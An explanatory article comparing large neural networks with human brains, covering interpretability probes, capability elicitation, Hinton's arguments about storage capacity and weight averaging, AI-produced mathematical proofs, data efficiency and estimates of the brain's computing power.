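# Whether AI systems might be more capable than human brains in ways current interpretability cannot detect

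## What the question asks

The question is whether a large neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could be more capable than a human brain in ways that today's interpretability tools would miss. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, and most of its work concerns these networks. A training procedure produces them from examples, and researchers often cannot say how they do what they do. The best systems now match or exceed experts on many standardised tests, from undergraduate law exams to graduate-level science questions, but still fail at some basic tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

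The question combines three claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that a system outperforms people at some task. The second is that it gets its results through internal processes that brains lack. The third is that it could do more than anyone has yet seen it do. The first two are true of a pocket calculator, which beats everyone at long division and has circuits that work nothing like a brain. The third is false, because its engineers can list every operation it will ever perform.

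Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a system outperforms people, a tester needs scores from both on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, but doesn't need to look inside either. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, which showed how well they performed but not how they solved the problems. To show that a network works in a way that brains don't, researchers need an account of the mechanism in the network and another of how brains do the same job, and both accounts are incomplete. For the claim that a system has abilities it hasn't yet shown, reliable success proves that an ability exists, but repeated failure doesn't prove that it is absent, because another prompt might have worked.

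### Neurons, parameters and synapses

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. In symbols,

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the incoming numbers. The weights w and the offset b are parameters: training fixes them, and they stay the same whatever the input. The output a is an activation, a number that exists only while the network handles one particular input. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before. In an image model, early layers might respond to edges and deeper ones combine the edges into faces.

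A language model uses this machinery to predict the next word. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. *A Full Description of an LLM*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses 16,384 numbers per token, so a passage of 1,000 tokens starts out as 16,384,000 activations in the first layer alone. Each later layer rewrites those lists, and a step called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for others. At the end, the network outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

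The parameters begin as random numbers, so at first the model produces gibberish. 3Blue1Brown's online course *Neural Networks* compares them to the dials on a very big machine. After each prediction, an algorithm turns the dials slightly in whatever direction would have made the right word more probable. It does this trillions of times, on models with billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, told the magazine that the work is like growing tomatoes, because you can water the plant and weed around it and still have no idea how it works. Developers later train the model further by rewarding some kinds of answer and penalising others, but they don't set the parameters by hand at either stage.

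In a brain, the nearest thing to a parameter is a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell affects another. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts the human total at 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses among some 86 billion neurons. Modellers commonly represent a synapse's strength as a single number, like a weight, but a real synapse passes on its chemical signal only with a certain probability, and its strength changes on timescales that start at milliseconds. The shape of the spine on the receiving cell varies enough to hold about 4.7 bits of information, close to the precision of the 4-bit weights that engineers now use to save memory. That estimate leaves out the release probability and the local chemistry. Weights have the advantage that anyone can copy them exactly and send them anywhere.

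Biological neurons also differ from artificial ones. A biological neuron sends brief, mostly all-or-nothing pulses, on average fewer than one a second, and its branches do some computing before the signals reach the cell body. Parameters and synapses are therefore not equivalent units, and neither count determines how capable the whole system is.

### Complete access, partial understanding

Researchers who have a network's files can read every parameter, record every activation, and change any of them to see what happens. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain plus an electrode on each neuron. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* reports that the electrodes widely used in behaving rodents record dozens to hundreds of neurons, and that functional MRI covers the whole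 brain but cannot resolve the activity of individual cells. Recordings from inside the human skull typically come from epilepsy patients whose surgeons are looking for the source of the seizures. Most of the contacts register large populations of cells across several cubic millimetres, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of that work, although finer wires can record single neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that recording a whole brain neuron by neuron is feasible only in very small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) contrasts the difficulty of following even one biological synapse over time with the models, which represent a synapse as a single number.

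The network's numbers are enough to recompute the model's output exactly, but that only runs the model again and does not explain it. An explanation would be shorter, and a person could use it to predict what the model will do with a prompt nobody has tried. The sixteen million activations for a short essay do not help with such predictions.

The structure of the networks also makes them hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine describes models that follow different procedures for slight variants of one task, and models in which several independent clusters of components do the same thing. When researchers switch off one part, other parts sometimes take over its function. Researchers can also have strong evidence that a concept is located in one place, yet change how the model handles it by editing another. Methods for mapping a model's circuits have shown promise on particular abilities, but *Understanding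 Large Language Models* (2026) describes current explanations as typically covering only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

The claim about means is the hardest of the three to test, because researchers can observe everything inside an AI system but explain only parts of it, and they cannot observe most of what happens in a human brain.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

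A system's performance is what it did on one occasion, while its capability is what it can do under the best conditions anyone has found for it. Finding those conditions, through prompting, tools or extra training, is called elicitation. The distinction comes from cognitive science, where Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in the 1960s. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong if he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but he still has the skill. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (the scare quotes are theirs).

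Language models are unusually sensitive to how they are tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how a test can miss an ability. An early-stage model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still assign higher probability to the right completion. The paper also mentions a less obvious unfairness in comparisons with human subjects, who often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

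*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how large such effects can be by running five models in three scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and work in several steps. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks such as web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The weakest scaffold also had different tools, so not all of the difference comes from how it organised the work. Still, the most capable Anthropic model in the study gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

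*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that tests for dangerous abilities should aim for the level a motivated bad actor could plausibly reach with comparable effort. It also acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve the score, so testing has no clear stopping point and any measured capability is only the highest level found so far.

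Success can also mislead, because a system can give the right answer without having the ability being tested. Kevin might have memorised the labels on those particular vases. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question, which would answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a real case in which the language model BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied partly on a shortcut that accepts any second sentence built from the words of the first. Extra training makes it harder still to judge whether a model already had an ability, because training can add an ability as easily as uncover one.

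Capability also varies across abilities, so no single number captures it. A language model has far broader factual knowledge than any individual, but other abilities remain surprisingly limited and the weak spots are hard to predict. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) and many others call this pattern jagged. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose charting it by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and rating a system on each by the percentage of adults it outperforms. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could outperform 99 percent of the sample on one faculty and fall below the median on another.

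Such a profile would be good evidence about a system's results, but by design it leaves out how the system gets them. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that artificial systems will turn out to have cognitive processes that humans lack. The ten faculties come from research on people, so an ability that no person has would not get its own category and would show up, if at all, as an unusually high score in one of the ten. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin argue that abilities most humans lack are among the hardest to build benchmarks (standard test sets) for, because they are poorly understood.

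### Two senses of "detect"

When interpretability researchers detect something in a network, they have often found that a piece of information is present. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict one chosen property from the activations at one layer, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. In its simplest form, the probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + c), where h is the list of activations and W and c are parameters learned in training. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

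Detecting a capability requires measuring what a system can do with the information it holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap between holding information and using it in neuroscience. Scientists can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. The remedy in both fields is to remove or change the information and check whether behaviour changes as expected. However, if editing part of a network changes its output, the edit shows that the part mattered but may not show what it does, and if the output stays the same, another part may have compensated.

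A model's training text might contain two invented facts in separate places: Mira Holt wrote the novel *Salt Road*, and Mira Holt was born in Leith. One probe reads "Mira Holt" from the activations whenever a prompt mentions the novel, and another reads "Leith" whenever a prompt mentions Holt. If detection means showing that information is present, the researcher has detected everything. But the probes don't show what the model will do when asked where the person who wrote *Salt Road* was born. It may answer correctly at once, or only after writing down who that person is. It may fail because it can't connect the two facts. It may also answer correctly without combining them, because a third document said that the writer of *Salt Road* came from Leith.

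The probes give the same readings in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to test the model's behaviour, as others have done with real models, and then change its activations. If the model answers at once, the researcher can take the activations that represent the author in a question about another novel, whose author was born in Cork, and copy them into the question about *Salt Road*. If the answer switches from Leith to Cork, the model is using its representation of the author to find the birthplace.

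The gap grows quickly with scale. Suppose the model stores the birth years of 1,000 writers. Those writers form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and for each pair one could ask who was born first. A tool that found all 1,000 dates would have found everything the model stores on the subject, but it would not show whether the model can answer any of those questions. Interpretability could therefore miss an advantage over the human brain in two ways. The tools might overlook a representation, or they might find every representation without measuring what the network can do by combining them.

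### Where people disagree

Some researchers think that artificial networks already surpass brains in important respects, above all in how much knowledge they store in their connections. Others consider the brain the more capable learner, since people pick up new skills from a tiny fraction of the examples a network needs. Some take similarities between network activations and recordings of brain activity as a sign that both arrive at much the same representations, which would leave less room for networks to work in ways foreign to brains. Others expect networks to form concepts for which people have no words, and doubt that tools built around human labels would recognise them. People who test models for dangerous abilities worry most about skills that neither tests nor probes have yet revealed. Some interpretability researchers accept most of these difficulties but think their methods are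 improving fast enough to find much of what they now miss.

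## The case that artificial networks already surpass brains

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made the best-known argument that artificial networks already surpass brains in some ways. The largest chatbots have about a trillion connections, compared with about a hundred trillion in a human brain, yet they store far more knowledge than any person. Hinton infers that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. He thinks this may be backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all modern networks and that brains may not use. Digital networks can also be copied exactly, so thousands of copies can each learn from different data and then merge what they have learned, while people have to explain things to one another a sentence at a time.

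Hinton thinks digital networks are probably already far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and passing it on. But in November 2026 he estimated that AI was still three to ten years from being more intelligent than people overall, the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported.

### A change of mind in 2023

Until 2023 Hinton believed nearly the opposite. That October he told a panel at CBMM (2023), a centre for research on intelligence at MIT, that for 50 years he had expected AI to work better if it became a bit more like the brain. He had said something similar in an interview with the writer Martin Ford, part of which appears in the blog post *An excerpt from Martin Ford's excellent Architects of Intelligence* (2019). The brain might not use backpropagation, he said, and in that case whatever it did use would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems.

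Hinton changed his mind while looking for ways to make AI use less electricity. A digital chip uses enough power to make each transistor clearly on or off, and it needs many transistors to multiply two numbers. An analog chip could multiply in a single physical step, by applying a voltage across a component and taking the charge that flows through as the answer. But analog chips all differ slightly, so a network trained on one comes to depend on its quirks, and its weights are useless on any other. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A newer device can learn to imitate an older one's outputs, roughly as one person learns from another, but this is slow.

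In the spring of 2023 Hinton realised that his analog plan would have given up the main advantage of digital networks. In a June 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalled realising that digital AIs have something "much better than our brains", because copies can pool their learning. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023, as he was leaving Google, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He told the October panel that digital networks are probably a better form of intelligence, but one that couldn't evolve because it uses so much energy.

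### How much a trillion connections can store

Hinton compared the trillion connections in artificial networks with the hundred trillion in the brain in an interview for CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). In May 2023 he said that models know a thousand times as much as a person, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. By June 2025 the figure was "thousands of times more than any one person", in the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025) page. These are round numbers rather than counts, and whether they are possible depends on how much a single connection can store.

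Measuring how much a model has memorised is hard, because a model can produce a string that it never stored. For example, a model that has learned to add will give the right sum for two numbers that were not in its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training small language models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so a model can do well only by memorising. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to store, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

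They then asked how many bits the trained model saves. By a standard result in information theory, someone who has the model can write down a sequence x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to that sequence. For N sequences, the amount the model has memorised is therefore

M = 704N − [−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂) − … − log₂ p(x_N)].

If the model has memorised every sequence perfectly, each p(x) is 1, the bracket is zero and M equals 704N. If it has learned nothing, the bracket equals 704N and M is zero. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets until M stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, M levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 sequences or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average across all the models was about 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and only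 3.8 when it took up 32. The researchers' main estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes.

The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from a 2015 paper by Thomas Bartol and colleagues, who used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same nerve fibre to the same receiving branch. The two synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the tissue sets it. The pairs matched so closely that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit between the smallest synapse and the largest, and log₂ 26 is 4.7. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. The total would be ten times as large at the top of the range that Olin-Ammentorp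 gives for the number of human synapses.

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to estimate how much a person remembers, which neither number measures. He took experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later sat memory tests, and calculated how much information they must have kept to score as they did. The result was one or two bits per second of study, which projected over a lifetime gives about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

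| What the figure describes | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| What a person retains | Landauer's estimate, 10⁹ bits | 125 MB |
| What a trillion parameters could store | 3.6 bits × 10¹² | 450 GB |
| What a brain's synapses could store | 4.7 bits × 10¹⁴ | 59 TB |

On these figures, the model's storage capacity is less than a hundredth of the brain's maximum but 3,600 times what a person retains. Both can be true because the billion bits Landauer estimated a person retains would fill only about two millionths of the brain's maximum. Hinton's observation is therefore at least arithmetically possible, since a chatbot could know a thousand times as much as a person by filling a little over a quarter of its capacity.

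The comparison is weak, though, and the model's capacity may be the least reliable number in it. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of at most 20 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter estimate extrapolates by a factor of 50,000. They also call their result a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, in very small networks, the smallest of which stored under 5,000 bits. At that rate a trillion parameters would hold about 100 gigabytes, which is about 800 times Landauer's figure rather than "thousands of times more."

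Unlike random tokens, real text also has patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity is full, it memorises fewer individual passages and begins to learn these shared patterns. Large models must rely heavily on such patterns. One version of Llama has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it can store only about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model mostly holds a compressed summary of its training text, and nobody has a good way to count the facts in it.

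Both figures for the brain also have problems. Bartol and colleagues measured the size of synapses in a rat as a stand-in for their strength. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ assumes that experience sets every human synapse independently, which nobody has shown. Many of those synapses also help people see, walk and keep their balance, which a chatbot doesn't do. Landauer counted only what people could show on a memory test, so his total leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The 3,600-fold gap is therefore between the most a network could store and the least a person demonstrably keeps.

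Storage is also a poor guide to ability. A one-terabyte hard drive has room for twice as much as the trillion-parameter model, but it can't answer questions. The method of Morris and colleagues also doesn't show where in a network the 25 million bits are, because it uses only the network's output probabilities. Networks may fit so much in through superposition, the hypothesis that their representations of different concepts overlap.

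### Whether backpropagation is a better learning rule

Hinton's explanation for the mismatch is the learning rule. Backpropagation starts from a measure of how wrong the network's output was, called the loss, L. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each parameter w would change L, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

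where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the answer for every parameter at once. Changing the parameters one at a time to see what happened would take a trillion separate runs for a trillion-parameter model.

A synapse would need some equivalent of that signal, indicating how much the synapse contributed to an error that may show up many cells away. Hinton told Ford that there were reasons to think the brain doesn't work this way. In his talk abstract, he adds that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. If brains have only a cruder signal, they might need many more connections to store the same knowledge.

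This is an inference from results, since nobody knows what the brain's rule is. Hinton himself said in July 2025, in the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, "We never did figure out how the brain actually learns". Chatbots may also know more than people simply because they train on far more text than anyone could read. On the CBMM panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. Making use of that data required a good learning rule, but the amount of data could account for much of the gap. To show that the rule itself is better, researchers would have to compare a network and a person after the same experience, and in such comparisons people have usually seemed to learn better.

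### Copies that pool what they learn

The argument about copies depends much less on unknown facts about the brain. Suppose two copies of a network start out identical, and parameter number 17 stands at 0.50 in both. Copy A trains on French law, and backpropagation favours raising number 17 by 0.04. Copy B trains on chemistry, and there it favours lowering number 17 by 0.02. The software averages the two changes, sets number 17 to 0.51 in both copies and does the same for all the other parameters. The copies are then identical again, and each has changed in response to text that only the other one processed. With n copies the rule is

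w ← w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n,

where each Δ is the change that one copy's data calls for. It works because number 17 does the same job in every copy. No synapse in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in anyone else's, so two people couldn't average their synapses even if they had the technology. In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, Hinton asked his audience to imagine a thousand students who each take one course and end up knowing all thousand, according to an unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

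Hinton puts the content of a sentence at roughly 100 bits. In the June 2026 interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average. That is ten billion times as much. His multiples vary from talk to talk, partly because the size of the imagined network does. According to the Bristol abstract, copies share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people. The summary of another January 2026 lecture, also from Stellar Moments, gives a multiple of ten million, based on a billion bits.

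All of these multiples overstate how much knowledge the copies share. Every copy already has the starting parameters, so an update can't contain more information about the world than the text that produced it. If a copy has processed a million sentences of 100 bits each, its update conveys at most 100 million bits of new information, even if it alters a trillion parameters. Averaging the updates does save time, because ten thousand copies can process ten thousand different parts of the internet at once, and each ends up with roughly what it would have learned by processing all of them itself. This is still a large advantage over people, who each have to read everything themselves.

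Hinton sometimes describes this as if it happened continuously. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said in the talk that Brown reported. A Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), objects that this misdescribes today's chatbots. Developers do most of the training before they release a model, and its weights then stay fixed while people use it. A chatbot seems to learn from a conversation because the software keeps the earlier messages and feeds them back in. The objection is right about chatbots in use, but it doesn't apply to training, where developers do merge updates from many copies.

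Networks that are not copies of each other can also share knowledge, though less directly. In distillation, engineers train a smaller network to match the predictions of a larger one. The larger network gives a probability for every possible next token, about 32,000 in Hinton's example, whereas ordinary text gives only the word that came next. The smaller network learns even from differences between tiny probabilities. For example, a model labeling a picture of a BMW will rate "garbage truck" as very unlikely, but far more likely than "carrot".

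Fast learning of this kind makes a network more knowledgeable, but it adds nothing that researchers couldn't in principle find in the final parameters.

### Mathematics that no person had done

A chatbot may know more than any one person without knowing anything that people as a whole don't. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because nobody has solved them. Hinton has argued that AI should do especially well in mathematics. According to Glavcom's Ukrainian report *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот*, he told a summit in New York that mathematics is a closed system with clear rules, so a program can propose conjectures, test them and learn from its mistakes without new outside data. He said that AI had proved a theorem of Paul Erdős that same morning, with a method nobody had thought to apply.

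A larger result followed in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof.

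In November OpenAI released solutions to what the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts calls her field's two big open problems (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One concerns linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets every nutritional requirement. Unlike earlier efficient methods, the new algorithm doesn't need more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a fairly short path of edges always connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

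These results show that AI systems have produced correct mathematics that no person had managed to produce, and establishing this did not require looking inside a model. Lean, the program that checked the Hirsch proof, tests whether each line follows from the ones before, regardless of who or what wrote it. On the CBMM panel in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that when a chatbot solves a hard problem, it is difficult to tell whether it reasoned or had seen something similar in training. Open problems remove this doubt because a model can't have seen a solution that nobody had found.

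OpenAI's agents may still have seen the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents finished an argument that people had begun. Doing that in 88 hours would still be remarkable, but it would be weaker evidence that the agents think in ways people don't.

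The amount of effort also complicates the comparison with a brain. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century of continuous work. That work could be a great deal of fairly ordinary reasoning, or it could include steps no mathematician would have thought of, and checking that the proof is correct doesn't show which.

The successes also don't show how reliably a model can repeat them. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI learned which problems the model could handle by having it try all 4,000.

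## The case that brains are still the more capable learners

After Hinton lectured at the University of Cambridge in 2023, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher there, replied to his argument about copies in the blog post *Mortal Komputation*. Huszár agrees that identical digital networks can pool what they learn, but argues that having many copies helps only if each one learns about as much per interaction as a person does.

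Learning from fewer examples matters more when examples are scarce. If each copy of an AI system needs ten thousand times as many examples as a person, ten thousand copies will finish no sooner than one person would. Developers can make up the difference with more text from the internet, but they can't get more cases of a disease that only a hundred people have. Ten thousand copies would have to learn from the same hundred cases as a single doctor, and whichever learner got more out of each case would do better.

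The newest models partly answer the objection. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt reports that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. So within a game, a model can now learn about as much per move as a person. But its parameters don't change while it plays. It reasons over a record of its moves, and it has already trained on trillions of words.

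### How much experience each learner gets

Estimates based on recordings of family life suggest that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, used that range in 2023 to set a limit of 100 million words. At that rate, a child hears between 36 and 126 million words over 18 years, and a keen reader adds perhaps a couple of million a year. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is between 90,000 and 310,000 times as many as a child hears. The psychologist Michael Frank estimated a similar gap of four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023).

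Some of that gap comes from how developers train models. On the BabyLM competition's tests, which mostly covered grammar and sentence comprehension, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. A network can apparently learn a good deal of English grammar from a childhood's worth of text, and it mainly learns other things, such as law and chemistry, from the trillions of extra words.

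People also learn from far more than words. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, some fifty times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. The estimate assumes that each of two million nerve fibres carries ten bytes a second, which may be much too high. Children who are blind from birth get none of this visual data and still learn to talk. Evolution gives every child a head start, but the human genome holds under a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strengths of a hundred trillion synapses. Genes can supply a learning procedure and some rough wiring, but the rest has to be learned from experience.

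Hinton accepts that people learn from much less data than AI models do, and he attributes this to the two facing opposite problems. In a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit, he pointed out that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds. That is 100,000 synapses for every second of life, so the brain has plenty of capacity and must learn as much as it can from each experience. A model like Llama, by contrast, is trained on far more text than it can store. Backpropagation may be better at fitting a lot of data into limited capacity, while whatever the brain does may be better when experience is scarce.

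If Hinton is right, Huszár's objection and the argument about chatbots' knowledge are compatible, because a chatbot could know more than anyone alive and still learn more slowly than a person when given a new problem with few examples.

### What a single neuron can do

Hinton's comparison treats each synapse as one connection, which would understate the brain if its cells process their inputs in complicated ways. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured how complicated this processing is in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They sent random pulses to a detailed computer simulation of one large cell from a rat's cortex (the brain's outer layer) and recorded, millisecond by millisecond, when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the firing from the same pulses. Accurate prediction required five to eight layers. One network that worked well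 used about 900 artificial neurons, in seven layers of 128, to imitate the one cell.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a molecular gate on the receiving side of many synapses. The gate opens fully only if a chemical signal arrives while that part of the cell's branch is already active, so the effect of one input depends on nearby inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one layer between input and output could imitate the cell.

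The result shows only how large a network of one particular design had to be, and another design might be smaller. *The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) describes an artificial unit with a built-in memory that fades slowly, as a real cell's does. It matched the same simulation with fewer than 10,000 parameters, or under eight for each of the simulated cell's 1,278 inputs. On this evidence, counting synapses understates the brain's size by a factor of less than ten, which would still leave it with the equivalent of several hundred times as many connections as a trillion-parameter model. Both studies imitated a cell whose synapses stayed fixed, so neither directly tests how well a neuron learns.

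### How much computing a brain does

Uncertainty about neurons carries over into estimates of the whole brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His unit is the FLOP/s, one basic arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, per second. The method he leans on most multiplies three numbers:

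operations per second = synapses × pulses per second × operations per pulse.

He uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 pulse per second. Reproducing the effect of one pulse at one synapse could take anywhere from 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range. Two of those four factors of ten come from not knowing which details of a synapse matter to the brain's computation.

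Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial systems that do roughly what the retina does, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Another of his estimates uses the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, which limits a brain running on 20 watts to about 10²¹ to 10²² erasures a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is under 10 percent.

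Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip could match a brain's computing power, and at the top of the main range it would take a hundred. Developers now train models on many thousands of chips, so the brain has no clear advantage in raw computing power unless the true figure is near the physical limit.

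Very little of the brain's computing shows up in what people do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, which makes about 10 bits per second. Expert speedcubers who solve a scrambled puzzle cube blindfolded first memorise its arrangement, one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, in about five and a half seconds, which is about 12 bits per second.

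The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that such figures include only deliberate choices and leave out the constant adjustments that keep a person upright on rough ground. A low rate of output can also follow a lot of thinking. A chess player who thinks for an hour and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits. Zheng and Meister's figure does rule out inferring a person's abilities from the brain's computing power, since most of that power serves something other than the choices a test would record.

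### Learning on the job

People go on learning throughout their lives. Developers could keep training a released chatbot on each user's work, but a network that trains only on new material tends to lose its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same parameters serve many purposes. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 and contributes to both French grammar and chess. Further training on chess alone may move it to 0.70, and nothing in the chess data moves it back to a value that works for French. Developers get around this by mixing old material in with the new, which makes updates slow and expensive. In 1995, the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues proposed an influential theory that the brain solves a similar problem with two systems. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new events quickly, and the cortex absorbs them slowly, mixed in with older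 memories.

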